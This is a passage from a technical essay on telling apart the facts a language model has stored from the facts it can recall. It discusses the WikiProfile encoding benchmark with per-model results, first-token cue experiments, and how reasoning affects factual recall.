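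Even a perfect probe would show only whether information is available in a representation. As *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out, a model may never use that information when it answers. The 1,000-sample study is good evidence that output probabilities can understate what a model has stored, but the 9% figure depends on a single kind of probe and models with at most 9 billion parameters.

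### Encoding and recall in newer models

Calderon and colleagues use a model's behaviour, rather than probes, to test whether it stores a fact, so they can also study models whose weights are not public. Their WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, each with ten questions. They tested 13 models with and without thinking, and sampled eight answers to each question.

Two of the ten questions test encoding. In one, the model continues the original Wikipedia text from just before the answer. A passage about the Scottish band Love and Money, for example, names three of its founders and breaks off after "along with bassist". In the other, the model sees nearly the same text, followed by a direct question about the bassist. A fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable answers to either question are right.

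Four more questions test whether the model knows the fact. Two ask, in different words, which bassist helped form Love and Money. The other two ask the reverse, which band the bassist Bobby Paterson formed. The model must answer all four correctly more than half the time.

The two rules differ because one tests whether the model stores the fact and the other tests whether it knows the fact. The original passage resembles the text from which the model probably learned the fact, so one success there is evidence of storage, while a failure might only mean that the model continued the sentence differently. Knowledge should not depend on how the question is worded, so a single failure counts against it. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions.

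The table shows the percentage of facts in each category for five of the models.

| Model | Encoded, known without thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | Encoded, not known either way | Not encoded, known with thinking | Not encoded, not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 3.2 | 14.0 |
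| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

Frontier models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without thinking. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that were not encoded.

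The strict rule for knowledge accounts for part of the gap between encoding and recall. GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of the facts it had encoded when Calderon and colleagues counted only the direct questions, 26% when they counted only the reverse ones, and 35% when it had to pass both. The failures also include facts that the model gets right in, say, three of eight samples. Many of these "recall failures" would therefore not look like missing facts to someone who asked the direct question many times.

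Failures were more common for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 85% of the encoded facts from the most visited pages but only 63% from the least visited. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for nearly every model, but the gap mostly disappeared in the multiple-choice versions. Given a bassist, a model could often pick the right band from the options even when it could not produce the band's name.

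### Could the passage give the answer away?

Encoding rates of 95% or more would mean little if the passages made the answers easy to guess. A passage that mentions "the capital of Scotland" and stops before the city's name would test general knowledge, not memory of the passage. The median passage in WikiProfile has 100 words, which is long enough to contain less obvious clues.

Calderon and colleagues guarded against this when they built the benchmark. The answer never appears in the passage, and they used a language model to reject facts whose answers seemed trivial or guessable. Models tested with thinking switched off also could not work through the clues in writing.

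Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, so a small model cannot infer most answers from the passages. Even if all of that 14% came from clues in the passages, the same clues could explain only a small part of Gemini 3 Pro's 98%. However, a stronger model may infer more from a passage, such as a city from the names of nearby streets. The difference in how often thinking helps is also consistent with real storage, but facts that are easy to infer from a passage might also be easy to infer with thinking.

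A more direct control would use passages about events after a model's training ended. The model cannot have stored these facts, so its success rate would estimate how often the passages alone are enough. The same problem arises with a much smaller clue in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), which gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them complete it. Among answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in English, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy.

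One token can still reveal a lot. If the answer is a playwright and begins with "Shakes", a model hardly needs to remember who wrote the play. Sok and colleagues therefore call errors that the token corrects "cue-recoverable" and do not assume that the facts are encoded. As a control, they compared the correct first token with the start of a wrong answer of the same type and about the same probability under the model. The models continued the correct start more confidently, which suggests that they recognised it. A model could also correct most of the cue-recoverable errors by reasoning, without any clue. These results support the general claim that models store facts they fail to produce, but they do not show how many of WikiProfile's encoded facts came from clues in the passages.

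### What scatter on one question can still establish

Concluding from one question that a fact is absent is most reasonable for a small model. Of the facts that Gemma 3 1B did not know without thinking, only about 14% were encoded. For Gemini 3 Pro, about 93% were, so a failure usually meant that the model had stored the fact but could not supply it reliably. These percentages apply to the Wikipedia facts in the benchmark, and more obscure facts may well be missing from frontier models too. Because the definition of knowing is strict, the percentages also do not apply exactly to questions whose right answer never appears. Still, when the only evidence is a set of samples, "not recalled with this prompt" is a more accurate label than "absent".

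In experiments that give a model a text contradicting its memory, an experimenter may classify a fact as absent from the model's parameters because the model never answered the question correctly without the text. But the text may resemble the source from which the model learned the fact, and so help it recall the right answer. The model would then seem to reject the text despite having no stored fact that contradicts it.

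A verdict of "conflicted" has a similar weakness. Two peaks can come from guessing (see the sixth section), and the model may be guessing because it cannot recall a fact it has stored. For example, a model might split its answers between 1932 and 1934, and give 1931 only when it continues a Wikipedia article about the bridge.

The encoding test alone cannot separate conflict from poor recall, because it only shows whether the model has encoded the right answer. A model might complete one article with 1931 and another, mistaken article with 1932, and so have encoded both. An experimenter who knows the likely competing answer can run the test on sources for each. If only 1931 is encoded, the problem is more likely to be recall than conflict. The reverse question is less useful for years, because many bridges opened in 1931, but it works well for facts that link two names.

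### Should the model reason before it answers?

Reasoning can produce answers that almost never appear in samples drawn without it. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on two sets of questions, with reasoning switched on and off. They drew up to 100 samples per question and counted the questions with at least one right answer. Reasoning raised this number for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The gain was no larger for questions that needed several steps, so most of it probably came from better recall.

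Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. When asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with it. The reasoning contained no useful facts, and the model still answered 2018 when the researchers replaced it with "Let me think." repeated to a similar length. Across SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, such filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2%.

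Related facts also help. The model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning but succeeded after listing the earlier kings. It also succeeded with reasoning off when the researchers removed any statement that gave away the answer and put the remaining facts in the prompt.

The same process can also produce wrong answers, because the model may invent the facts it then relies on. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. On a second set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions cause errors both in the reasoning and in the answer, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

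Reasoning changes what the samples measure, because each answer then depends on the text the model has just written. It also lets a model infer answers it has not stored. Among the facts that GPT-5 answered correctly only with thinking, about 4% had failed the encoding test. The share was about 14% for GPT-5-mini, so a right answer after thinking is weaker evidence of storage in the smaller model.

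Agreement among answers sampled after reasoning is also weak evidence that the model has no competing answer stored. If a model splits evenly between 1931 and 1932 without reasoning but always answers 1931 with it, the reasoning may have helped it recall the date, or may only have led it to choose one of two stored answers. Reasoning can make wrong answers more consistent too, as Althoubi found with Qwen3 models.

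Reasoning should be off when testing whether a model holds a unique answer that it can give directly. If the answers scatter or the right one is missing, a second set of samples with reasoning on can show whether the model can reach it. The two sets should stay separate, because pooling them would mix two different distributions. The method of reasoning also matters. In Calderon and colleagues' study, models trained to think gave right answers more consistently when thinking, whereas asking the larger Gemma 3 models to reason step by step produced more occasional successes but fewer consistent ones. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, find that even models trained to reason do not use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that further training can improve how they reason for recall. A fact may therefore still be stored even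 if the model fails to recall it with reasoning on.
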